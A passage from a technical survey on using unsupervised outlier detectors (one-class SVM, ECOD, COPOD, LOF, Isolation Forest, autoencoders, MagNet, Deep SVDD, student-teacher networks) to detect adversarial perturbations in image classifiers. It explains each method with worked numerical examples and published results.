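The parameter $\nu$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the maximum share of fitting images that can fall outside the boundary and the minimum share that must be support vectors. With 50,000 images and $\nu=0.05$, at most 2,500 fall outside and at least 2,500 are support vectors. In practice, $\nu$ sets the approximate false-positive rate on the fitting data, though the rate on new clean images can be higher.

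The kernel width, which $\gamma$ controls, determines how tightly the boundary follows the data. A large $\gamma$ makes the kernel narrow, so that each fitting image sits on its own small island and every new photograph falls outside. A small $\gamma$ makes all images look alike. To see what this means for an attack, suppose that a photograph's distance from the nearby support vectors grows from 10 to 10.15, as in the earlier nearest-neighbour example:

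| $\gamma$ | Similarity before | Similarity after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3072 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.368 | 0.357 | 0.011 |
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The drop is largest near $\gamma=0.01$, but even there it is small compared with the differences among clean images. At that value, a clean photograph 9 units away has a similarity of 0.445 and one 11 units away has 0.298, a difference of 0.147. The kernel also depends only on Euclidean distance, which ignores how much clean images vary in each direction. A one-class SVM on raw pixels should therefore miss most small attacks. Whitening the pixels first would help, because it stretches the directions in which clean images vary little.

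*On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* (Marques, Swersky and colleagues, 2023) lists sensitivity to the scaling of the data and to outliers in the fitting data as weaknesses of boundary methods in general. An advantage of these methods is that a boundary takes fewer examples to learn than a full probability distribution. The paper also notes that the right parameter values are often not obvious and are usually left to the user. A defender who has no adversarial images to test on cannot try several widths and keep the one that detects the most.

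### Scoring one pixel at a time

Estimating a probability distribution over 3,072 values at once takes far more images than anyone has. Several detectors avoid this problem by scoring each value separately and adding up the scores.

The **histogram-based outlier score** (HBOS) builds one histogram per pixel value from the clean images. If $h_j(x_j)$ is the height of the bar that contains the image's $j$-th value, the score is

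$$\mathrm{HBOS}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\frac{1}{h_j(x_j)}.$$

PyOD lists HBOS among the proximity-based detectors, although a histogram estimates probability. Rare brightness levels have short bars in the histogram and add more to the score. With ten bars, each 0.1 wide, a change of 8/255 moves a value into a different bar only about 31% of the time. The other 69% of changes don't affect the score.

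**ECOD** replaces the histogram with ranks, so there is no bar width to choose. For each value, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, compute the share of fitting images with a value at or below it, $\hat F^{\text{left}}_j$, and the share at or above it, $\hat F^{\text{right}}_j$. They add up the negative logarithms over all the values:

$$O_{\text{left}}(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log \hat F^{\text{left}}_j(x_j),\qquad O_{\text{right}}(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log \hat F^{\text{right}}_j(x_j).$$

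A third sum, $O_{\text{auto}}$, uses the left tail for each pixel whose values are skewed to the left and the right tail for every other pixel. The outlier score is the largest of the three sums.

Suppose every pixel of the test image starts at its median over the fitting images, and the attack moves half of the pixels to the 45th percentile and the other half to the 55th. Each move down adds $\ln(0.50/0.45)=0.105$ to the left-tail sum, and each move up subtracts $\ln(0.55/0.50)=0.095$. These changes nearly cancel, so the sum over all 3,072 pixels increases by only about 15. If pixels were independent, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 55 among clean images. Neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, so the actual standard deviation is larger, which makes the attack even harder to distinguish from normal variation.

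### Changes in how pixels vary together

Cancellation is one weakness of these scores. Another is that a detector that scores each pixel separately has no record of which combinations of values are normal. The two-pixel photograph from the previous section makes this easy to see. Its shared brightness has a standard deviation of 0.3 and its contrast a standard deviation of 0.01, and the image starts at the average, where both pixels are at their medians. After a move of length 0.05, the scores are:

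| Move | Squared Mahalanobis distance | ECOD score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.39 |
| Both pixels brighter | 0.03 | 1.67 |
| One brighter, one darker | 25 | 1.40 |

ECOD gives the brightened image the higher score, although it is far more ordinary than the other image. Each of the two pixels in the third row has moved by only 0.17 of its standard deviation, and ECOD does not account for them moving in opposite directions.

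*Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) describes a way to produce outliers of this kind. The method fits a distribution to each column of a data set and then draws the values for each column independently, so every column looks normal but the combinations of values do not. HBOS and ECOD would give such points about the same average score as the regular data.

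Li and colleagues acknowledge that ECOD assumes independent dimensions, and they show where it performs poorly. In the Ionosphere data set, the outliers mingle with normal points instead of lying in the tail of any dimension. ECOD ranked ninth of twelve detectors there, with an AUROC of 0.831, while the nearest-neighbour detector ranked first with 0.927.

#### What COPOD adds

The name COPOD, for copula-based outlier detection, suggests a solution. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on one another, separately from how each one is distributed. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution $F$ with continuous variables has exactly one copula $C$ such that

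$$F(x_1,\dots,x_d)=C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big).$$

Here $F_j$ is the distribution of variable $j$ alone. In principle, $C$ contains the information that HBOS and ECOD lack.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, begin with an empirical copula, which counts the fitting points that lie below the new point in all dimensions at once. With thousands of dimensions this count is almost always zero. Their derivation then replaces it with a product:

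$$\hat C(u_1,\dots,u_d)\approx \prod_{j=1}^{d}P(U_j\le u_j)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}u_j,$$

where $u_j=\hat F_j(x_j)$. This step is valid only if the dimensions are independent, and it removes the dependence that the copula was there to describe. What remains is a sum of $-\log u_j$ over separate pixels, with the same three sums and the same maximum as in ECOD. The published results bear this out. In both papers, the version that uses left tails only has an average AUROC of 0.506 over 30 data sets, and the full version has 0.824. COPOD as published therefore adds nothing to ECOD for an attack that changes how pixels vary together.

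A real copula model is possible, but it is large. In *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*, Pearson, Zanello and colleagues (2026) build the dependence among $d$ variables from pairs, using $d(d-1)/2$ pair-copulas. For each one, they choose a type of dependence and fit its parameters. A CIFAR-10 image would need about 4.7 million pair-copulas.

#### The code differs from the papers

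PyOD's version of COPOD differs slightly from the one in the paper. Li and Zhao's *Source code for pyod.models.copod* takes a maximum for each pixel and then adds the results, whereas the paper adds first and takes the maximum of the sums. PyOD's version still scores each pixel separately.

The code also adds the new images to the fitting data and recalculates all the ranks before scoring, as does PyOD's ECOD code. An image's score therefore depends on the other images in its batch. For example, if an MNIST border pixel is zero in all 10,000 fitting images, a single attacked image that brightens it has a right-tail share of 1/10,001, which adds 9.2 to the image's score. If the batch contains 1,000 attacked images that all brighten the pixel by the same amount, the share becomes 1,000/11,000 and the pixel adds only 2.4 to each image's score. Testing adversarial images in one large batch can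 thus make them look more normal than testing them one at a time.

The border pixel is also an exception to the rule that these detectors miss small changes. Its value never varies across clean images, so any change to it falls in the far tail.

### Angles instead of distances

Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) relies on the fact that a point in the middle of a cloud has other points on all sides, while a distant point has them all in roughly the same direction. For a point $x$ and every pair of other points $a$ and $b$, it computes a cosine weighted by distance, and then takes the variance over all pairs:

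$$\mathrm{ABOF}(x)=\mathrm{Var}_{a,b}\left(\frac{(a-x)^\top(b-x)}{\|a-x\|^2\,\|b-x\|^2}\right).$$

A low variance marks an outlier, so programs reverse the sign to get an outlier score.

The attack in the test case barely changes the angles. If two neighbours each lie 10 units from the image in perpendicular directions, moving the image 1.74 units perpendicular to both reduces the angle between them from 90 to 88.3 degrees. The weights also barely change, because the distances grow by only 1.5%.

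PyOD's *Tabular Detectors* page describes two versions. The original uses all the fitting points, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of points. The fast version uses only the nearest neighbours. With the default of five neighbours, it calculates the variance from ten pairs of points.

### Nearest neighbours and Local Outlier Factor

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest fitting point. Variants use the average or median distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it assumes that one distance scale suits every region. Handwritten 1s, for example, resemble each other closely, while 8s vary more, so an ordinary 8 may score higher than a damaged 1.

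Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues proposed, compares a point with its own neighbours instead. It takes four steps:

1. Find the $k$ nearest fitting points of $x$, written $N_k(x)$. The distance from any point $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour is its $k$-distance.
2. Compute the reachability distance from $x$ to each neighbour $o$, which is the ordinary distance or the neighbour's $k$-distance, whichever is larger: $r_k(x,o)=\max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\ \|x-o\|\}$. This prevents very close pairs from producing extreme densities.
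3. Compute the local density, $\rho_k(x)$, as 1 divided by the average reachability distance from $x$ to its neighbours.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by that of $x$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}.$$

A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger value means it is more isolated than they are.

Take fitting points at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a line, with $k=2$, and a new point at 0.8. Its neighbours are 0.3 and 0.2, at distances of 0.5 and 0.6, so the kNN score is 0.6. Both distances are larger than the neighbours' own $k$-distances of 0.2 and 0.1, so the average reachability distance is 0.55 and the density is 1/0.55, or 1.82. For each neighbour, the average reachability distance is 0.15 and the density 6.67. The LOF is 6.67/1.82, or about 3.67. The same steps for the fitting point at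 5 give a very different result:

| | New point at 0.8 | Fitting point at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbours | 0.3 and 0.2 | 6 and 7 |
| kNN distance | 0.6 | 2 |
| Average reachability distance | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Local density | 1.82 | 0.67 |
| Average density of the neighbours | 6.67 | 0.67 |
| LOF | 3.67 | 1 |

The kNN distance ranks the point at 5 as the stronger outlier because it is far from its neighbours. LOF ranks the new point higher because it lies just outside a very tight cluster, whereas every point in the other group is far from its neighbours.

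How much an attack raises an image's LOF depends on how crowded the image's surroundings are. If its neighbours are 10 units away and about 10 units from each other, a sideways move of 1.74 raises the LOF from about 1 to 1.015, which is too little to notice. If the photograph has near-duplicates at a distance of 1, the same move doubles that distance and raises the LOF to about 2. LOF should therefore catch some attacks on images from dense regions that a single kNN threshold would miss. However, LOF and the kNN score share the weakness of the one-class SVM's kernel, because they also measure plain distance.

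The LOF score is also sensitive to $k$. A small $k$ makes the score depend on a few chance neighbours, and a large $k$ mixes regions of different density, which LOF is meant to avoid.

### Distances in high dimensions

Distances between random points vary less, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points in a unit square are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, nearly half the average. Two random images with 3,072 independent values between 0 and 1 are 22.6 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.24, about 1% of the average. The relative spread shrinks because the squared distance is a sum of $d$ independent terms, so its average grows in proportion to $d$ but its standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt d$. A point's nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than the other points, so a score that depends on the nearest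 neighbour is not very informative.

This effect, called distance concentration, is a common objection to using kNN and LOF on images. The calculation exaggerates it because pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the photographs behave as if they had many fewer dimensions. Risse and colleagues measured a wide range of distances between classes on CIFAR-10.

That range does not help detect attacks. In the artificial data, a sideways move of 1.74 lengthens a typical distance by 0.07, or 0.28 standard deviations. Among real photographs, the same move adds 0.15 to a distance of 10, which is 0.05 standard deviations if the standard deviation of those distances is 3. Raw-pixel distance fails here mainly because clean photographs differ so much from one another, and less because distances concentrate.

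### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the others. To build each tree, the program draws a random sample of the fitting data, usually 256 points. It picks a random pixel and a random value between that pixel's smallest and largest values in the sample, then splits the points at that value. It repeats this in each group until every point is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. If all of a pixel's values but one lie between 0 and 1 and the remaining value is 10, the first cut on that pixel isolates that point 90% of the time. Outliers therefore tend to have short paths, meaning that it takes few cuts to isolate them.

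Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, give the score as

$$s(x,n)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the number of cuts on the path to $x$, $E[h(x)]$ is its average over all the trees, $n$ is now the size of the sample, and $H(k)\approx\ln k+0.5772$. $c(n)$ is the expected path length in a tree of $n$ points, and dividing by it puts the score on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. For $n=256$, $c(n)$ is about 10.24, so a point with an average path length of 10.24 scores 0.5, and one with an average path length of 5 scores $2^{-5/10.24}\approx 0.71$.

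Trees with 256 points usually stop at a depth of 8, because $2^8=256$, and the program adds an estimate for any points it has not yet separated. A path therefore tests at most 8 of the 3,072 pixel values, or about 0.26%. A forest of 100 trees tests at most 800 values to score one image, some of them more than once.

A changed pixel affects the path only if a cut falls between its old and new values. Near the top of a tree, where values range over most of the scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 crosses a random cut about 3% of the time. A crossing is more likely lower down, where the range is narrower. When the change crosses a cut, the image takes a new path that may be longer or shorter, so the differences partly cancel in the average over trees.

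Isolation Forest is also poorly suited to detecting unusual combinations of neighbouring pixels, because a path has to test both pixels to detect one. A CIFAR-10 image has 5,952 pairs of side-by-side or stacked values in the same colour, and a path with 8 random choices includes both values from at least one such pair only about 3.5% of the time. The method works best when there are few inputs and each one is informative. Liu and colleagues use it this way, giving it two measurements per image instead of the pixels: the reconstruction error of an autoencoder and a comparison of the classifier's outputs.

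### Feature bagging

Feature bagging runs another detector, usually LOF, many times, each time on a different random subset of the pixels, often between half and nearly all of them. It then takes the average or maximum of the scores. This helps when an outlier is unusual in only a few pixels and the rest obscure the difference, because some subsets leave out many of the irrelevant pixels.

Running a detector on a subset of the pixels does not make a change spread evenly over the image easier to detect. If a run uses half of the pixels, the squared length of the attack and the squared distance between clean images both fall by half. A distance of $\sqrt{50}$ becomes $\sqrt{50+1.5}$, an increase of 1.5%, the same as with all the pixels. Averaging over many runs makes the score more stable but does not widen the gap between clean and adversarial images.

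### What the methods cost

Running time limits which of these detectors a defender can use on every incoming picture. The table shows roughly how the work grows with $n$ and $d$, and the number of basic steps to score one CIFAR-10 image against 50,000 training images:

| Detector | Work to fit | Work to score one image | Steps for one CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA or Mahalanobis | $nd^2+d^3$ | $d^2$ | 9.4 million |
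| MCD | the same, for many trial subsets | $d^2$ | 9.4 million |
| One-class SVM, $\nu=0.05$ | $n^2d$ or more | at least $\nu nd$ | at least 7.7 million |
| HBOS | $nd$ | $d$ | 3,000 |
| ECOD or COPOD, with sorted values stored | $nd\log n$ | $d\log n$ | 50,000 |
| ABOD, all pairs | none | $n^2d$ | 4 trillion |
| kNN, without an index | none | $nd$ | 154 million |
| LOF, without an index | $n^2d$ | $nd$ | 154 million |
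| Isolation Forest, 100 trees | 100 trees of 256 points | 8 cuts per tree | 800 |

Feature bagging multiplies the computation of its base detector by roughly the number of runs. For ECOD, Li and colleagues give a fitting time proportional to $nd$, leaving out the factor for sorting. In their tests of COPOD on an ordinary laptop, 10,000 rows with 1,000 columns took 5.2 seconds, and a million rows with 10,000 columns took about an hour and a half. PyOD recalculates the ranks for every batch, so ECOD and COPOD are slower in use than one would expect from the table, especially for images that arrive one at a time.

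A common way to speed up the slower methods is to run PCA first and keep only the leading components, which reduces $d$ from thousands to perhaps fifty. This discards the directions in which an adversarial image's faint change is easiest to see, though it is often harmless for ordinary outliers. If the test attack is spread evenly over 3,072 components, keeping the first fifty reduces its length from 1.74 to $1.74\times\sqrt{50/3072}\approx 0.22$, while the clean images keep most of their variation.

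## Autoencoders and other neural detectors

Unlike a classical detector, which uses a formula someone chose in advance, a neural detector learns from clean images what to measure. Premise 3 still applies, so its outlier score has to rise when an attack moves the image.

The most common neural detector is the autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder $E$ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent vector, and the decoder $D$ turns that list back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the copies of $n$ clean images as accurate as possible:

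$$\min_{E,D}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-D(E(x_i))\|^2.$$

The outlier score of a new image is its reconstruction error, for example the mean squared error $\|x-D(E(x))\|^2/d$, where $d$ is again the number of values in the image.

Because the latent vector is too short to store every pixel, the network has to rely on regularities in the clean images, such as the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels. Unlike PCA's reconstructions, its copies can lie on a curved surface. If an attack pushes an image off that surface, the decoder should still return a copy on it, and the reconstruction error is the difference between the image and its copy.

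### Variational autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder places no restriction on where clean images end up among the possible latent vectors. A variational autoencoder (VAE) pulls them towards a known distribution, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every latent coordinate. Its encoder returns a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each coordinate, and the decoder works from a random draw with those values. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

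$$\tfrac12\sum_j\left(m_j^2+s_j^2-\ln s_j^2-1\right).$$

A coordinate with $m_j=0$ and $s_j=1$ adds nothing to the penalty, while one with $m_j=3$ and $s_j=1$ adds 4.5.

A VAE therefore provides two measurements. The reconstruction error shows how far the image is from the surface of possible copies, and the penalty shows how unusual its position on that surface is. But the penalty and the random draws limit how much detail the latent vector can carry, so VAE copies are often blurrier and clean images have larger errors too.

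### What reconstruction error needs to work

The reconstruction error reveals an attack only if the autoencoder copies clean images well and fails to copy the perturbation. These requirements conflict because a long latent vector lets the network copy clean images accurately but may let it copy the perturbation too. With a short latent vector, the network removes the perturbation along with much of the real detail.

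An autoencoder trained on clean images may still reconstruct other images well. Perera and Patel (2021), in *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition*, trained an autoencoder with only two latent dimensions on images of the handwritten digit 1. Some images of other digits had reconstruction errors as low as those of most 1s. If an autoencoder with such a small latent space can reconstruct a digit it was not trained on, it may well reconstruct a faint change to a digit it was trained on.

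An example with assumed numbers shows how much the quality of the clean copies matters. Suppose an FGSM attack with $\epsilon=8/255$ changes a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the autoencoder ignores the attack completely, returning the same copy as before. Write $r$ for the difference between the clean photograph and its copy, and $\delta$ for the attack. The new error is

$$\frac1d\|r+\delta\|^2=\frac1d\|r\|^2+\frac2d\,r^\top\delta+\frac1d\|\delta\|^2.$$

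The last term is at most $(8/255)^2\approx0.00098$. If the attack is unrelated to the copying error, the middle term is close to zero, so the attack adds at most about 0.00098. If the errors of clean photographs are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.003, the attack raises the score by about a third of a standard deviation. A threshold with a 5% false-positive rate then catches about 9% of attacked photographs, and the AUROC is about 0.59.

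The calculation leaves out several things. The network may copy part of the perturbation, and if it copies half, the added error falls to a quarter, about 0.00025. The attack may also change the copy itself, which could raise the error by more than 0.00098. The middle term matters if the perturbation tends to point the same way as the copying error, which is possible because both often consist of fine detail. Finally, real errors cannot be negative and usually have a long upper tail, so a bell curve fits them poorly.

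The added error grows with the square of the budget. Under the same assumptions, the 5% threshold catches 37% of attacks at 16/255 and nearly all of them at 32/255.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed an early defence based on autoencoders. Its detector rejects images with a large reconstruction error. Its "reformer", also an autoencoder, reconstructs each remaining image and passes the copy to the classifier, in the hope that the copy no longer contains the perturbation. Both are trained only on clean images, and the detector's threshold is set using clean validation images. On MNIST, for instance, each of two reconstruction detectors could reject at most 0.1% of the validation images.

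For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added a detector that compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for the autoencoder's copy. If the copy removes the perturbation, the predicted label may change even when the two images look almost the same. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical. If the classifier gives the same class nearly all the probability both times, the divergence is close to 0 even when the raw class scores differ, so MagNet divides the raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. For example, suppose two classes have raw scores of 30 and 5 for the image, and 15 and 5 for the copy. Without the division, the leading class has a probability above 0.9999 in both cases. With a temperature of 10, its probability is 0.92 for the image and 0.73 for the copy.

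MagNet's published accuracy was at least 99% on nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and between 76.3% and 100% on ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy here is the share of images that the detector rejected or whose reformed copy the classifier labelled correctly, so it is not a detection rate. The tests also included altered images that had never fooled the classifier. With the weakest FGSM attack on MNIST, the undefended classifier already labelled 96.8% of the images correctly.

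MagNet's design accounts for the fact that reconstruction error misses small changes. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the detector as a filter for large perturbations and the reformer as a way to correct small ones. In Meng and Chen's CIFAR-10 test with the Carlini-Wagner attack, the defense relied mainly on the reformer when the attack had low confidence and made small changes, and mainly on the detector as confidence rose. Overall accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence but stayed above 80%.

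Aldahdooh and colleagues later tested the detector without the reformer, using only reconstruction error. They aimed for a 5% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, but the measured rate was 0.77%. The table compares their results with the example above, after moving its threshold to the same false-positive rate:

| FGSM budget | Most the attack adds to the squared error | Detection rate in the example | Measured detection rate |
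|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.00098 | 1.8% | 0.72% |
| 16/255 | 0.0039 | 13% | 3.11% |
| 32/255 | 0.016 | 99.8% | 100% |

At 8/255, the detector flagged attacked photographs no more often than clean ones. A threshold with a true 5% false-positive rate would have caught more of the attacked photographs, but these figures give no evidence that it would have separated the two groups well.

The retest measured the average absolute error instead of the squared error, which may partly explain why the measured rates are lower than those in the example. Suppose the copy misses a pixel by 0.07, and the attack moves that pixel by 0.031, up or down with equal chance. The error becomes 0.101 or 0.039, so the average is still 0.07. The average absolute error rises only when the attack's change is larger than the copying error. A change of 32/255, or about 0.125, raises it from 0.07 to about 0.125.

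The detector did better on MNIST, with an average detection rate of 78.69% over 19 attacks and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. It caught all the FGSM and BIM images, whose budgets started at 32/255, but only 11% of the PGD images limited to an $L_2$ distance of 1. That rate rose to 61% at a distance of 1.5 and 93% at 2. Digits on a plain black background are easy to reconstruct, so the errors on clean images are probably small and a moderate change stands out.

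*Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) also evaluated MagNet's detector on its own. The paper's new detector did better on every CIFAR-10 attack tested but had a higher false-positive rate, so the comparison doesn't show which detector better separates clean from adversarial images. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) had already challenged the full MagNet defence, including its reformer.

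### Autoencoders on hidden layers

In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders on the classifier's hidden-layer activations. They reasoned that each layer can enlarge a small change in its input, so an attack that is faint in the pixels may be obvious in deeper layers.

They placed a Wasserstein autoencoder at the end of each main block of layers and trained it on clean images only. This relative of the VAE compares the latent vectors of a whole batch with the target distribution. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the same statistic that Grosse and colleagues used to compare batches of images.

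Each autoencoder provides two measurements per image, the reconstruction error of the activations and the length of the latent vector, called the latent norm. When the 64 latent coordinates follow the target bell curve, the norm is usually close to $\sqrt{64}=8$, so much smaller or larger values are unusual. An Isolation Forest fitted on clean training data combines the measurements into one outlier score. With four autoencoders, it receives only eight numbers per image, which suits it far better than thousands of pixels.

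Wójcik and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier, DenseNet and ResNet, on three data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They kept only adversarial images that fooled the classifier. They also added random noise to clean images and counted the results as normal, so a detector that responded to any disturbance would do badly. The figures are AUROCs in percent, where 50 is guessing:

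| Classifier and data set | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.38 | 97.51 | 94.20 | 65.31 | 68.15 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 97.95 | 95.68 | 87.19 | 61.86 | 62.28 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.50 | 94.07 | 93.70 | 83.80 | 84.81 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.24 | 94.93 | 77.25 | 78.19 | 74.29 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 95.59 | 80.23 | 70.98 | 71.06 | 73.02 |
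| ResNet, SVHN | 98.90 | 95.49 | 83.62 | 89.36 | 90.02 |
| Average | 94.1 | 93.0 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 75.4 |

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the attacks designed to minimize the change to the image, are the hardest to detect on average. They stop soon after the label changes, so they are unlikely to push the activations far from those of clean images. Wójcik and colleagues found that the activations stay among the normal ones through several layers and separate only near the end of the network. As they increased the budget of other attacks, the images moved steadily away from the clean data, mainly because their reconstruction error rose.

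The size of the change doesn't fully explain how well the detector works, though. On ResNet, the detector did no better against PGD than against DeepFool on any of the three data sets, although PGD uses a larger budget. PGD images also became easier to detect as the attack took more steps, and Wójcik and colleagues don't explain why. The extra steps may change the activations more even when the pixel changes stay within the same limit.

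Adding the latent norm to the reconstruction error did not always help. For DeepFool on ResNet and CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error alone scored 83.21, but combining it with the latent norm lowered the score to 78.19. The latent norm alone scored 46.24, slightly worse than guessing. For PGD on ResNet and CIFAR-100, the latent norm did better than the reconstruction error, scoring 76.67 against 58.00. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell which measurement to leave out.

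A supervised classifier trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images did much better with the same measurements. For DeepFool on DenseNet and CIFAR-10, it reached 88.26, compared with 65.31 for the Isolation Forest. The reconstruction errors and latent norms therefore contain useful traces of the attack. An outlier detector misses many of them because it cannot distinguish unusual combinations caused by an attack from ordinary variation.

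### Deep SVDD

A neural detector doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Support vector data description (SVDD), a classical relative of the one-class SVM, draws a small sphere around the clean data:

$$\min_{a,R,\xi}\ R^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_i-a\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0.$$

Here $a$ is the centre, $R$ the radius and $\xi_i$ an allowance for image $i$ to lie outside. The constant $C$ sets the penalty for leaving images out.

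Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, first passes each image through a network $\phi_W$ with weights $W$. In its simplest form, training brings the outputs for clean images as close as possible to a centre $a$:

$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi_W(x_i)-a\|^2.$$

The outlier score is the squared distance $\|\phi_W(x)-a\|^2$ between the network's output $\phi_W(x)$ and a centre $a$. The centre is usually the network's average output for clean images at the start of training, and stays fixed afterwards.

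A network can achieve a perfect training result by returning $a$ for every input, but it then gives every image a score of zero and detects nothing. Perera and Patel list this collapse among the method's risks. Leaving out the constant (bias) terms in the network's layers and keeping the centre away from zero makes the collapsed solution harder to reach.

Even without a collapse, Deep SVDD trains the network to ignore differences among clean images and does not train it to respond to adversarial changes. Whether an adversarial image's score rises depends on how the network happens to treat directions in which clean images hardly vary. Deep SVDD avoids the problem of autoencoders copying the perturbation, but its network could just as well suppress the perturbation and map the image close to the centre.

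The usual benchmark for these methods trains on one class and treats the other classes as outliers. In the results that Perera and Patel collected, the average AUROCs were:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM on whitened PCA coordinates | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.897 | 0.594 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |

Deep SVDD beat the autoencoder on both data sets, but on CIFAR-10 it only matched the one-class SVM. These outliers are pictures of different objects, so the ranking may not hold for adversarial images. Perera and Patel also report a small test on attacked stop signs, which a later section covers.

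### Students that imitate a teacher

Another way to avoid reconstruction is to measure how badly one network imitates another. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapted a method that Bergmann and colleagues developed to find defects in manufactured goods.

The teacher is a ResNet-18, the same kind of network as the classifier under attack. Ten smaller student networks learn to predict the teacher's internal features for each patch of a clean image. An attack that changes the classifier's label should also change the teacher's features, and the students have not learned to predict the changed features. The students also have a different architecture from the teacher, which makes them less likely to match its features on adversarial images by chance.

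For patch $p$, let $t_p$ be the teacher's feature vector, $s_{m,p}$ the prediction of student $m$, and $\bar s_p$ the average of the $M$ predictions. The detector calculates

$$e_p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|s_{m,p}-t_p\|^2,\qquad v_p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|s_{m,p}-\bar s_p\|^2.$$

The first quantity, $e_p$, measures how far the students are from the teacher, and the second, $v_p$, how far they are from each other. Suppose two students predict a single feature. On a clean patch, the teacher's value is 1.0 and the students predict 0.9 and 1.1, so both quantities are 0.01. If an attack moves the teacher's value to 2.0 and the predictions to 1.2 and 1.6, $e_p$ rises to 0.40 and $v_p$ to 0.04. The detector standardises both quantities with their averages and standard deviations on clean images, adds them, and averages the sum over all patches.

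Rojas measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 20%, since higher rates would be useless in practice. The maximum is 0.2, and guessing gives 0.02. Dividing the result by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range. The table shows the results for PGD on four data sets, including ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For comparison, it includes a detector that measures Mahalanobis distances in the classifier's hidden layers:

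| Data set | Detector | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Students | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.1862 | 0.1999 | 0.1999 | 0.2000 |
| SVHN | Students | 0.1064 | 0.1849 | 0.1985 | 0.1998 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.0785 | 0.1566 | 0.1957 | 0.1998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Students | 0.0462 | 0.0874 | 0.1670 | 0.1983 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.0963 | 0.1671 | 0.1977 | 0.2000 |
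| ImageNet | Students | 0.0212 | 0.0231 | 0.0295 | 0.0675 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.1334 | 0.1542 | 0.1754 | 0.1908 |

The perfect MNIST scores are weak evidence of adversarial detection, because almost none of the altered digits were adversarial. At 4/255, the classifier still labelled 99.5% of them correctly. On ImageNet, the same perturbation budget reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, but the students' score was barely above guessing. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the average detection rate was 44% for the students and 84% for the Mahalanobis detector.

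The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Mahalanobis detector used FGSM images to learn how to combine its layers. The student networks were trained only on clean images, but Rojas used FGSM images to choose which version of them to keep.

Rojas suggests that the students fall behind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because more varied images make the teacher harder to imitate. Large errors on clean images would hide the effect of an attack, as they do in an autoencoder. Larger students might narrow the gap, but the thesis doesn't show by how much, because Rojas did little tuning on ImageNet and trained the detector there only once.

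## What the detector reads: pixels, hidden layers or outputs

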